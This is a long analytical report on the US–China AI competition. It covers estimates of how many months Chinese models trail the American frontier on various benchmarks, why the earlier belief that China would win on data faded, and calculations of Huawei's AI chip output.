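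Assessments of AI adoption are more favorable to China. In *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025), the London think tank Chatham House took Huang's remark about a Chinese victory seriously because American companies were already choosing cheap Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said that his company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Chatham House was concerned that this competition could expose a bubble in American AI investment, which could happen even if American models stayed ahead.

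*US AI lead vulnerable to China amid 'structural challenges'* (Chow, 2026) reports a University of Hong Kong academic's argument that China's strengths in energy and industrial applications could erode the American lead. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's priorities. Recorded Future thinks adoption will very likely decide which country gains most from AI. It couldn't say which country was ahead, though China led in AI patents in many industries.

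State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* predicts that a Chinese lab will overtake its American rivals on a major leaderboard. It also predicts that the first effects will be commercial, as buyers and developers stop assuming that the best models are American.

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, November 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese developers. Gul is writing about the economics of AI, but the number of developers could also matter for AGI, since only one has to succeed. If 30 Chinese companies each had an independent 1% chance of being first, China's total chance would be about 26% (1 − 0.99³⁰). However, their chances are not independent, because the same chip shortage holds most of them back and a method that one of them publishes soon reaches the rest. The best few companies may therefore account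 for most of China's chance, with the others adding little.

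## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models now?

Estimates published in 2026 put the best Chinese models six weeks to eight months behind the best American ones, with most between four and eight months. The low figures come mainly from tests of coding and office work, and the high ones from cybersecurity tests and from private tests that developers can't prepare for. All of the estimates measure how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have now.

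### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Developers and evaluators rarely test every model on the same benchmarks, and a simple average would be unfair to a model that took harder ones. Epoch AI deals with this in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by using item response theory, a method from educational testing. As scaling01 explains, each AI model gets a capability and each benchmark gets a difficulty, which is the capability at which a model would score 50%. Each benchmark also has a slope, which describes how sharply scores rise with capability. A model's expected score is then:

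1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Epoch AI chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the available scores.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50%, and one at 160 should score 88%. But a model at 170 should score 98% and one at 180 nearly 100%, so the same 10-point difference in capability barely changes the score. Two models with similar scores on an easy benchmark can therefore score very differently on a harder one.

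Epoch AI measured the gap in months by taking the best Chinese model on each day since 2023 and finding the last date when the best American model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest gap ran from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023 until a Chinese model first surpassed it in May 2024. The data run to about December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

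Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or six under a stricter rule. This is roughly China's lag behind the United States, because nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights and the American frontier is closed. For the four-month figure, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times on random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of those runs. For the six-month figure, the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the closed model's.

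Over the same period the open models were 8 points behind on average. Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. So the same data can support a gap of four, six or seven months.

### User votes on Arena

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index compared the best American and Chinese models by their scores on Arena, a leaderboard based on user preferences that was formerly called Chatbot Arena. The American model had 1,503 points and the Chinese one had 1,464, a gap of 2.7%.

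That percentage means very little. Arena's scores work like chess ratings, where only the difference between two players matters. A lead of 39 points means that users should prefer the American model about 56% of the time:

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, users would still prefer the American model 56% of the time, but the percentage gap between the scores would shrink to 1.6%. Measuring the gap in months would require knowing when the best American model last scored 1,464.

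Users can split their votes almost evenly between two models whose abilities differ substantially. If both models answer an ordinary question correctly, users can only choose by style, and they may seldom ask a question that only one of the models can answer.

Arena also runs a leaderboard for web development. In April 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had 1,529 points there and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,565, according to *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That gap implies that users would prefer the American model's work about 55% of the time. By July, Kimi K3 was ahead of every American model on that leaderboard, though it measures only web development.

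### Government evaluations

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models that were two months old.

CAISI's method resembles the ECI, but it treats each task as a separate exam question. It also gives equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Three tests show most of the gap between DeepSeek V4 and GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

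| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |
| Translating software into another programming language | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |

The software translation test and the puzzles are not public, so developers could hardly have trained their models on them. That fits the suspicion that Chinese developers tune their models to well-known tests. But the mathematics and science questions are also too easy for both models to reveal a large gap. Both explanations are probably partly right.

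CAISI gave GPT-5.5 an overall score of 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 a score of 800. On its scale, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving. This is a much bigger difference than the 56% preference on Arena, because CAISI tests whether models solve hard problems, while Arena measures which answers people prefer.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. However, it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on one public test to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI had also found the same pattern earlier in its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a Moonshot model from November 2025, which scored within a point of GPT-5 on a broad knowledge test but got 40% on a hacking test, compared with GPT-5's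 73.5%.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap in cybersecurity alone. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the leading open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and on simulated attacks on computer networks. One simulated attack, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

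Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a model four months older, on the short tasks. On the simulated network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer of those tests. A model may also stop partway through an attack because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

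yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each open-weight model with the earliest closed model that had the same score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. The smallest gap on record was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and the largest was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind.

There are now five estimates for DeepSeek V4 Pro:

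| Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | 2.2 |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 |
| AISI, simulated network attack | more than 7 |
| CAISI, five fields | about 8 |

All five are about the same model, so their differences come from the choice of tests and the rule for matching that model with an older American one, not from changes in Chinese AI.

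### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and claimed that it performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available model (Gordon 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory*). By scaling01's count, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The oldest of those American models had been out for seven weeks, so K3 was hardly behind the American frontier on Moonshot's tests.

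Moonshot chose those tests, though. Of the 35, 24 were about vision or agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. None covered biology, chemistry or long documents, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics benchmarks among them. A company may have good commercial reasons to test what its customers use, but this selection also left out cybersecurity, where earlier Chinese models had done badly.

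Independent tests of practical work were nearly as favourable. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 at 57 on its index, behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 converted that score into a gap of about a month and a half, or nearly three months using trend lines. K3 also came second to Fable 5 on a separate test of office work, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). The test's files and tasks are fully private, so Moonshot can't have got this result by training K3 on them.

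The gap was wider on the ECI. scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5 for K3 from Epoch AI's first results and some of Moonshot's own. That put K3 between GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The score's 90% range was 153.9 to 158.2, which on Epoch AI's scores runs from about the level of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, to about that of GPT-5.5, from April 2026. The gap could have been anywhere from about three to seven months.

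Before Epoch AI's results were available, scaling01 used K3's Artificial Analysis score to predict an ECI score of 158.3. K3's preliminary score was almost 3 points lower, a gap equal to more than two months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness better than general ability, because agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of it. The ECI also includes harder mathematics, where K3 was weak.

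K3 did worst on cybersecurity. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, as Shen (2026) reports in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. K3 never achieved the most serious kind of attack, which lets an intruder run any code on the target, but the best American models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

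In "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and it was well ahead of GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking only a month earlier. The two institutes didn't estimate from these results how many months behind K3 is.

They had also switched off the safeguards on the American models, so these scores measure what the American companies can build rather than what their customers can use. That may help explain why K3 lagged more in cybersecurity than elsewhere. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Chinese developers can't distil hacking skills that American companies block their models from displaying.

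The ECI estimate of about five months is the most useful of these for forecasting AGI, because the ECI is the broadest measure. ExploitBench covers one narrow skill, and Moonshot picked its own tests.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Three months later, on October 23, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro. It is K3 with much more post-training, the stage in which developers improve a finished base model, often by letting it practise tasks. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 67.2% for Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same test, so Moonshot had not exaggerated.

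K3.1 Pro also passed GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). But *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by early December K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models.

That gap is much larger than in late April, when Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best open-weight models only three to six points behind, but the two gaps probably aren't on the same scale. K3.1 Pro scored about 46 or 47 in December, while the weaker K3 had scored 57 in July, so Artificial Analysis had presumably made the index harder. The index can still rank models on a given day, but comparing its point gaps across the year is risky.

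EconoTimes also reports that K3.1 Pro reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, according to a new measure called the Progress Index. The article doesn't name the American model, so it's unclear whether those three months are a gap to the frontier or to a weaker model.

Another coding test reverses the order of K3.1 Pro and GPT-6 Astra. Surge AI, which sells training data to AI developers, tests whether coding agents have the judgement of a very senior engineer, such as noticing hidden risks or recognising when technically correct code should not be released. Across 60 tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, GPT-6 Astra 31.1% and Claude Sonnet 5.5, the leader, 50.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder each scored 16.1%. On this test, China was well behind Anthropic and OpenAI but level with Google and Meta.

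The most recent estimate of the gap in months is for cybersecurity. In July, AISI warned that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made that spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, shows that one open-weight model has now done so. On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and AISI concluded that the gap of four to seven months had "broadly held".

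The true gap in hacking skill may be smaller than tests suggest, because Moonshot deliberately reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). As more developers do this, cyber tests will become a worse guide to what each country can build.

### Unreleased models, release dates and costs

American companies sometimes keep their best models private. Whether this makes the measured gap too small, as many people assume, depends on which models they keep private. K3 was at about the level of GPT-5.3-Codex, so its backward-looking gap depends on when OpenAI first had a model that good. As scaling01 notes, adding Mythos Preview to the comparison doesn't change K3's gap, because K3 was far below it. A much stronger private model does increase the distance in points and the time China will need to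 catch up.

Delays before release matter more, and scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in America could add about a month to the gap.

The estimated gap also depends on the date of measurement. Suppose Chinese companies release a new leading model every four months, and each one, on release, matches the American frontier of five months earlier. The gap then grows by a day every day, from five months to nine, until the next release brings it back to five. Measuring only on release days would give a gap of five months, while averaging over all days, as Epoch AI does, would give seven.

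Most of these comparisons ignore what a model costs to run. K3 cost more than Opus 4.8 on Artificial Analysis's office test and took nearly an hour per task. *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley* (Ji and Pedone, 2026) quotes an analyst who said that running it well requires Nvidia hardware costing $4 million to $6 million per rack. scaling01 argues that the gap would look larger if the comparisons accounted for efficiency, because a country with fewer or slower chips can run fewer copies of an equally good model.

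DeepSeek V4 Pro is a counterexample. On short cyber tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5 both solved every time, AISI estimated a cost of $0.28 per task for DeepSeek and $12.50 for Opus, about 45 times as much. These figures use advertised prices, which may not reflect what the companies pay to run the models. If evaluators gave each model the same budget instead of the same amount of text to generate, DeepSeek could make many more attempts, and the gap might shrink.

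The gap between open-weight and closed models also differs somewhat from the gap between Chinese and American models. Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, but that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months over nearly the same period. Part of the difference comes from the more lenient rule for catching up in the open-closed comparison, but American companies also made some of the best open models in the early years. Meta's Llama 2, released in July 2023, scored 113 on the ECI, while a model released a month earlier by the Chinese company Baichuan scored 90. The open-closed gap is a better proxy for the gap between the countries in recent years, because Chinese companies now make most of the leading open-weight models. It would stop being a good proxy if they stopped publishing their best ones.

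## Why was China once expected to win on data?

Between 2017 and 2019, several prominent people in technology expected China to match or overtake the United States in AI by the mid-2020s. Their main reason was data. AI systems at the time each learned a single task from a huge number of examples, and Chinese companies seemed able to collect more examples than anyone else.

### The case for Chinese data

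Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who had run Google's business in China, was the best-known advocate of this view. In a 2017 paper, he and Paul Triolo, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued that China's data advantage would be "insurmountable by other countries". According to Axios' *New paper* (2017), they calculated that Chinese people paid by phone 50 times as much as Americans, used phones for food delivery 10 times as much and used shared bicycles 300 times as much. In their paper, they also put China behind in engineering talent and in the hardware for robots and self-driving cars, as Quartz reported, so China's data advantage would have to make up for both weaknesses.

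Lee developed the argument in *AI Superpowers* (2018). According to Fortune's review (2018), Lee claimed that AI was moving from an "Age of Discovery" to an "Age of Implementation", in which competent engineers with a lot of data would matter more than brilliant researchers. That September, Lee told a forum that if data were petroleum, China would be Saudi Arabia (Gao and Wu, *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil*, 2018).

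Lee also roughly estimated the size of the advantage in a talk that appears in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*. A Chinese app might have three to four times as many users as its American equivalent and record three to four times as much about each of them, because Chinese people paid, shopped and travelled through their phones. That would give it 9 to 16 times as much data, which Lee rounded to 10. With equal skill and funding, he argued, the Chinese company would build better AI. Lee told the McKinsey Global Institute that most Chinese users would give up some privacy for convenience, which made the data easier to collect.

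Lee's firm invested only in China, and mostly in AI, so he had a financial interest in the forecast. His argument assumed that there would be no second breakthrough as large as deep learning, the method of training many-layered neural networks that had made AI useful. But he acknowledged that this assumption "may very well be wrong", and said that the United States would probably lead if another breakthrough came.

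Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, gave a bolder forecast in 2017 while summarising a plan the Chinese government had just published. Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) quotes him as saying that China would catch up by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The forecast is often credited to him, but the transcript in CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017) shows that he told the audience he was summarising the plan. The plan's actual goal for 2030 was for China to become "the world's primary AI innovation center", according to Creemers, Triolo and Webster, in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*.

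When an audience member asked Schmidt for his own view, he said the American lead would last another five years, and that China might be at about the same level by then. That forecast was still too favourable to China, since some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022.

### Early criticism

Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, tested the claim that data could outweigh everything else. Ding estimated each country's share of the world's AI capability from four inputs: hardware, data, research and commercial activity. With the inputs weighted equally, China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only on data, with 20% of the world's mobile phone users against 5.5% for the United States.

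Ding then asked how much more important data would have to be than each of the other inputs for the two countries to tie. If *w* is the weight on data and the others each have a weight of 1, the scores are equal when:

5.8 + 16.8 + 25.9 + 20*w* = 46.2 + 37.3 + 41.1 + 5.5*w*

This gives a *w* of about 5.2, which Ding reported as "over four times". Even that may be too low, because counting phone users by country leaves out the foreign customers of American companies. Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide in 2019, while WeChat, China's main messaging app, had 1.1 billion.

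Ding also doubted that Chinese privacy rules would stay weak. In January 2018 the government had released a standard on personal information that Samm Sacks judged more demanding than the European Union's rules. Chinese restrictions on moving data across borders could also put China at a disadvantage if companies elsewhere pooled their data.

Those user figures come from MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), in which the analyst Matt Sheehan divided data into five dimensions. He called his judgements relatively subjective.

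| Dimension | Ahead in 2019 | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | mixed | Chinese apps grew faster at home, but American ones had more users worldwide |
| Depth | China | phones recorded more of people's daily lives |
| Quality | United States | records were more accurate and more often digital |
| Diversity | United States | users came from many countries and spoke many languages |
| Access | China | cities shared camera footage with companies |

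A year later, *Messier than Oil*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), looked at military uses of data. It concluded that comparing countries' total data was an oversimplification, because a developer needs cleaned and labelled data for a particular application, so China's commercial data would do little for its weapons. *The Geopolitics of Data*, a summary of the research, gives the example of a self-driving tank, which would learn little from civilian traffic. Another CSET brief, *The Question of Comparative Advantage in Artificial Intelligence*, found that neither country had a general advantage in data and that comparisons made sense only for specific sectors.

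### Evidence from facial recognition

The best evidence for the data argument comes from facial recognition, where the Chinese state had data that companies could not easily get elsewhere. Facial recognition software needs video of many faces from different angles, which Chinese police forces record with street cameras. A company that wins a police contract can train its software on this footage and then use what it has learned in a commercial product, such as a system that tracks shoppers.

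*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) measured how much this helped. It compared only companies that had won police contracts, because a contract also brings money, reputation and political connections, which could help a company even without the data. It classed a contract as "data-rich" if the local area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and "data-scarce" if it had fewer. It then counted each company's new software products before and after its first contract, and compared the change between the two groups.

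Within three years, a data-rich contract led to about 1.9 more commercial products than a data-scarce one, an increase of 20.2% over the level before the contract. Based on the study's standard error, the 95% range is roughly 0.8 to 2.9 products. Companies with data-rich contracts also made 2.9 more products for government use, an increase of 51.9%. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, and the commercial result held when the researchers excluded Beijing and Shanghai or adjusted for contract value and local wealth.

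This is good evidence that government data helped Chinese facial recognition companies, but the effect was moderate. By the same estimates, companies with data-scarce contracts gained about 5.8 commercial products over the three years, so the extra cameras increased the gain by about a third. The study mainly counted products and did not compare Chinese companies with American ones. It also examined whether data from one use of facial recognition helped with another, whereas Lee's forecast depended on data giving China an advantage across AI as a whole.

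### Why the argument lost force

Large language models changed which data mattered most. They learn to predict text on a wide range of subjects, and most of that text comes from the open web. Records of phone payments and bicycle trips contain very little of what the models need to learn.

China is short of Chinese-language data on the open web. Chinese makes up 5.2% of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, and English 43.2%, according to Hot Air's *Vanishing Archives, Faltering Algorithms* (2025). The Next Web's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026) puts Chinese at only 1.3% of web content and English at 49%. WeChat and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, were among the apps that once seemed to guarantee China's advantage. They have plenty of Chinese material but add to the shortage by not sharing it with outside developers.

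Much of the remaining text is a poor sample of Chinese thought and knowledge. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* found that about 1.64% of the documents in the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of training text, closely matched state-coordinated media. That was roughly 41 times the share that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Roach (2023) argued that language models create a dilemma for Beijing because the models benefit from the free flow of ideas.

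However, Chinese developers can download the same English pages as American companies, so the dominance of English didn't give the Americans a matching advantage. Chinese and Western models perform almost identically in French and German, according to ovr.news' *AI Models Trained in China Prioritize English Too* (2026), which summarizes a comparison across 21 languages. A lack of good Chinese text probably hurts models most on Chinese subjects. Pierson and Wang recount in *China wants to shape what the World's AI knows* that, in an early test by researchers in Beijing, ChatGPT described Yao Ming, a male basketball player, as the first Chinese woman to play professionally in the United States.

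User data also transfers poorly between tasks. Lee himself described deep learning as a tool for one domain at a time, such as recognising faces or choosing advertisements. More data on bicycle trips can help a company decide where to put its bicycles, but it doesn't help a model write software. In CSET's *R&D Funding Will Help U.S. Retain AI Lead Over China*, Jason Matheny, then the center's director, said that data is not "a general-purpose resource".

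Lee had said that a second breakthrough might come, and he expected American companies to lead it if it did. Language models were arguably that breakthrough, and American companies led it. His forecast of a Chinese lead depended on AI remaining a collection of narrow tools, so it was more reasonable for facial recognition than for AGI.

Once developers everywhere could train on much the same text, compute became the scarce input. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, according to Asialink's *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*. Compute was also Lin Junyang's main reason for doubting that a Chinese company would soon take the lead.

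### Robots and factories

The old argument that China would win on data fits robotics better than language models. Developers cannot download enough examples of robots folding clothes or fitting parts together, so they have to record their own, and a country with more robots can record more. Around 16,000 humanoid robots were installed worldwide in 2025, almost 13,000 of them in China, according to 3DTested's *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier*. China also has the most industrial robots, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report from the German think tank MERICS.

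The Chinese government is paying for data collection too. In 2025 China set up more than 40 government-backed centres for training robots, and about 20 were fully running when the American think tank SCSP published *The Robotics Data Gap* in 2026.

Gasgoo's *The Second Half of Embodied AI* (2026), from a Chinese car-industry site, suggests that the first company to get millions or tens of millions of hours of physical data will shape the next generation of robots. If all 13,000 humanoids in China recorded useful work for eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 26 million hours annually. But the robots belong to many owners, and those that can't yet do a job reliably produce little useful data about how to do it.

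Chinese robotics companies are still short of data themselves. An article from the Fujian Provincial Government (2026) calls training data from real machines the industry's scarcest resource. Tech Buzz China's *China's humanoid robots aren't ready* reports that visiting Chinese robotics companies left its writer less convinced that household robots were close, but more convinced that China has an advantage in the way its factories, data, customers and local governments support one another.

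Some of this data is also available outside China. Xiong reports in *Data Hunger* that Nvidia used AgiBot World, an open dataset from a Chinese company, to train its humanoid-robot model GR00T N1. According to MERICS, China's humanoid industry depends on Nvidia's chips and software.

Data from factories might revive a broader version of the argument. *Two Loops* (2026), by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, describes cheap open models spreading through Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots, where they generate real-world data. Beijing also plans to build national AI datasets by 2028, The Next Web reports, although some publishers are adding bans on AI training.

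Industrial data has the same weakness as the bicycle-trip data, because records from a battery factory are mostly useful for running battery factories. Such records could still speed up China's adoption of AI.

Robot data could help a country meet the robotics criterion in Metaculus's AGI question, but it matters less if AGI only has to do cognitive work. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* describes a Chinese view that general intelligence will develop through interaction between a body, a brain and an environment. If that is right, robot data could matter even for a purely cognitive AGI. Today's best models have improved a lot without robot data, which is some evidence against that view.

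### Data made by AI systems

In 2019, Sheehan thought AI systems might one day generate much of their own training data, which would make user data less valuable and chips more valuable. Sheehan's example was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go from simulated games. Developers now do something similar when they have language models practise tasks in post-training.

This kind of data is unlikely to restore China's advantage, because making it takes compute. If both countries used the same share of their computing power to generate data, the United States could make about five times as much, based on Asialink's figures. Chinese developers can avoid some of this work by distilling American models, but that makes them dependent on the United States.

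## How many advanced AI chips can China make?

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million, each with nearly seven times the rated computing power of a Huawei chip, so Huawei's chips will have less than 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Huawei could make more chips if it had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data.

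### From wafers to computing power

Analysts usually start from factory capacity. A factory prints many copies of a circuit on a silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into pieces called dies, some of which have defects. Huawei's current chip, the Ascend 950, combines two processor dies with memory in one package, and some packages fail too. The supply of processor dies or memory, whichever runs out first, limits how many chips Huawei can make.

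The processor dies come mainly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimated that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Suppose Huawei gets a third of them for the Ascend 950:

- 20,000 wafers a month is 240,000 a year.
- A standard wafer, 300 millimetres across, has room for about 140 whole dies of 400 square millimetres, which is roughly the size of the Ascend 950's.
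- About 35% of the dies work. This figure extends an example from Epoch AI, in which 70% of phone-chip dies work and each covers 137 square millimetres. At the same density of defects, the share for the larger die is 0.7^(400/137), or 0.35.
- Each wafer therefore gives about 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips.
- If 80% of packages work, Huawei ends up with 20 chips per wafer, or 4.8 million a year.

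The memory calculation starts with CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which should be starting 30,000 HBM wafers a month by the end of 2026:

- That rate would give 360,000 wafers a year, but CXMT reaches it only in December, and a wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip. Epoch AI calculates that these two delays cut the year's output to a quarter, so only 90,000 wafers count.
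- Suppose each wafer holds 500 memory dies, enough for 62 stacks of eight, and a quarter of the stacks work. CXMT then has 1.4 million good stacks.
- Huawei gets 75% of these, plus everything from XMC, a smaller company that makes a tenth as much. That comes to 1.2 million stacks.
- The Ascend 950DT, the version with HBM, needs four stacks. If 80% of packages work, Huawei gets about 240,000 chips.

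Huawei would have enough processor dies for 4.8 million AI chips but enough Chinese HBM for only 240,000. Raising the memory yield from 25% to 50% would double that lower limit, but more wafers from SMIC would not change it. Epoch AI's model also gives 240,000, though the exact match is partly luck because the figures for memory dies per wafer and yield are round numbers.

Analysts compare chips by converting them into equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. An Ascend 950DT has about half the H100's processing speed, so 240,000 of them amount to about 120,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, about 200 times as many.

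Huawei reaches its expected 1.5 million chips by using other memory as well:

| Source of memory | Chip | Number | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower, non-HBM memory | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign stockpile, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |
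| Total | | 1,500,000 | 880,000 |

About a seventh of the computing power depends on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative, but removing the 80,000 chips from 2026 would lower the total by less than 5%.

Huawei's chips probably do worse in practice than these on-paper figures because its software is less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

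Dividing revenue by price gives a rough check on the number of chips. Epoch AI does this with Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The market-research firm TrendForce reports that at the start of the year a 950PR sold for about 60,000 yuan and a 910C for about 90,000. At seven yuan to the dollar, the 950PRs and 910Cs in the table would bring in the whole $12 billion. The 320,000 950DTs would add more than $6 billion at Epoch AI's assumed price of $20,000 each. Huawei may have left out the 950DT because it is due late in the year, or given large customers discounts, but the revenue fits 1.2 million chips better than 1.5 million.

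### Chipmaking without extreme ultraviolet light

The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose short wavelength allows very fine patterns. Export controls keep EUV machines out of China, and Epoch AI doesn't expect China to produce its own until after 2030. SMIC uses older deep ultraviolet machines. It can print finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra step takes time and can go wrong.

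SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The process that Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, uses for the new Rubin chip fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's through 2030, since SMIC's next process should improve density by only about 20%.

Huawei still plans to double performance in each of the next two generations. To do so, it would have to use larger dies or put more of them in each package, and both raise the risk of defects. Based on the phone-chip example, only 18% of dies as large as the 910C's (665 square millimetres) would work, about half the rate for the 950's smaller dies. Huawei probably made the 950's dies smaller for this reason, even though the resulting chip was slower.

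Huawei plans to start stacking processor dies on top of each other in 2030. Nvidia expects to do this in 2028 with denser dies. Stacking also increases losses, because every die in a stack has to work. If 12% of very large dies work, both dies will work in only 1% to 2% of random pairs, although a factory can improve on this by testing dies before joining them.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, reported that the gap between individual chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch AI now puts the gap at nearly sevenfold and expects it to reach 17.5-fold in 2027. Some of the increase is probably because the newer figures use a low-precision number format that recent Nvidia chips handle especially well. But the gap also widened because Huawei replaced the 910C with a slower chip.

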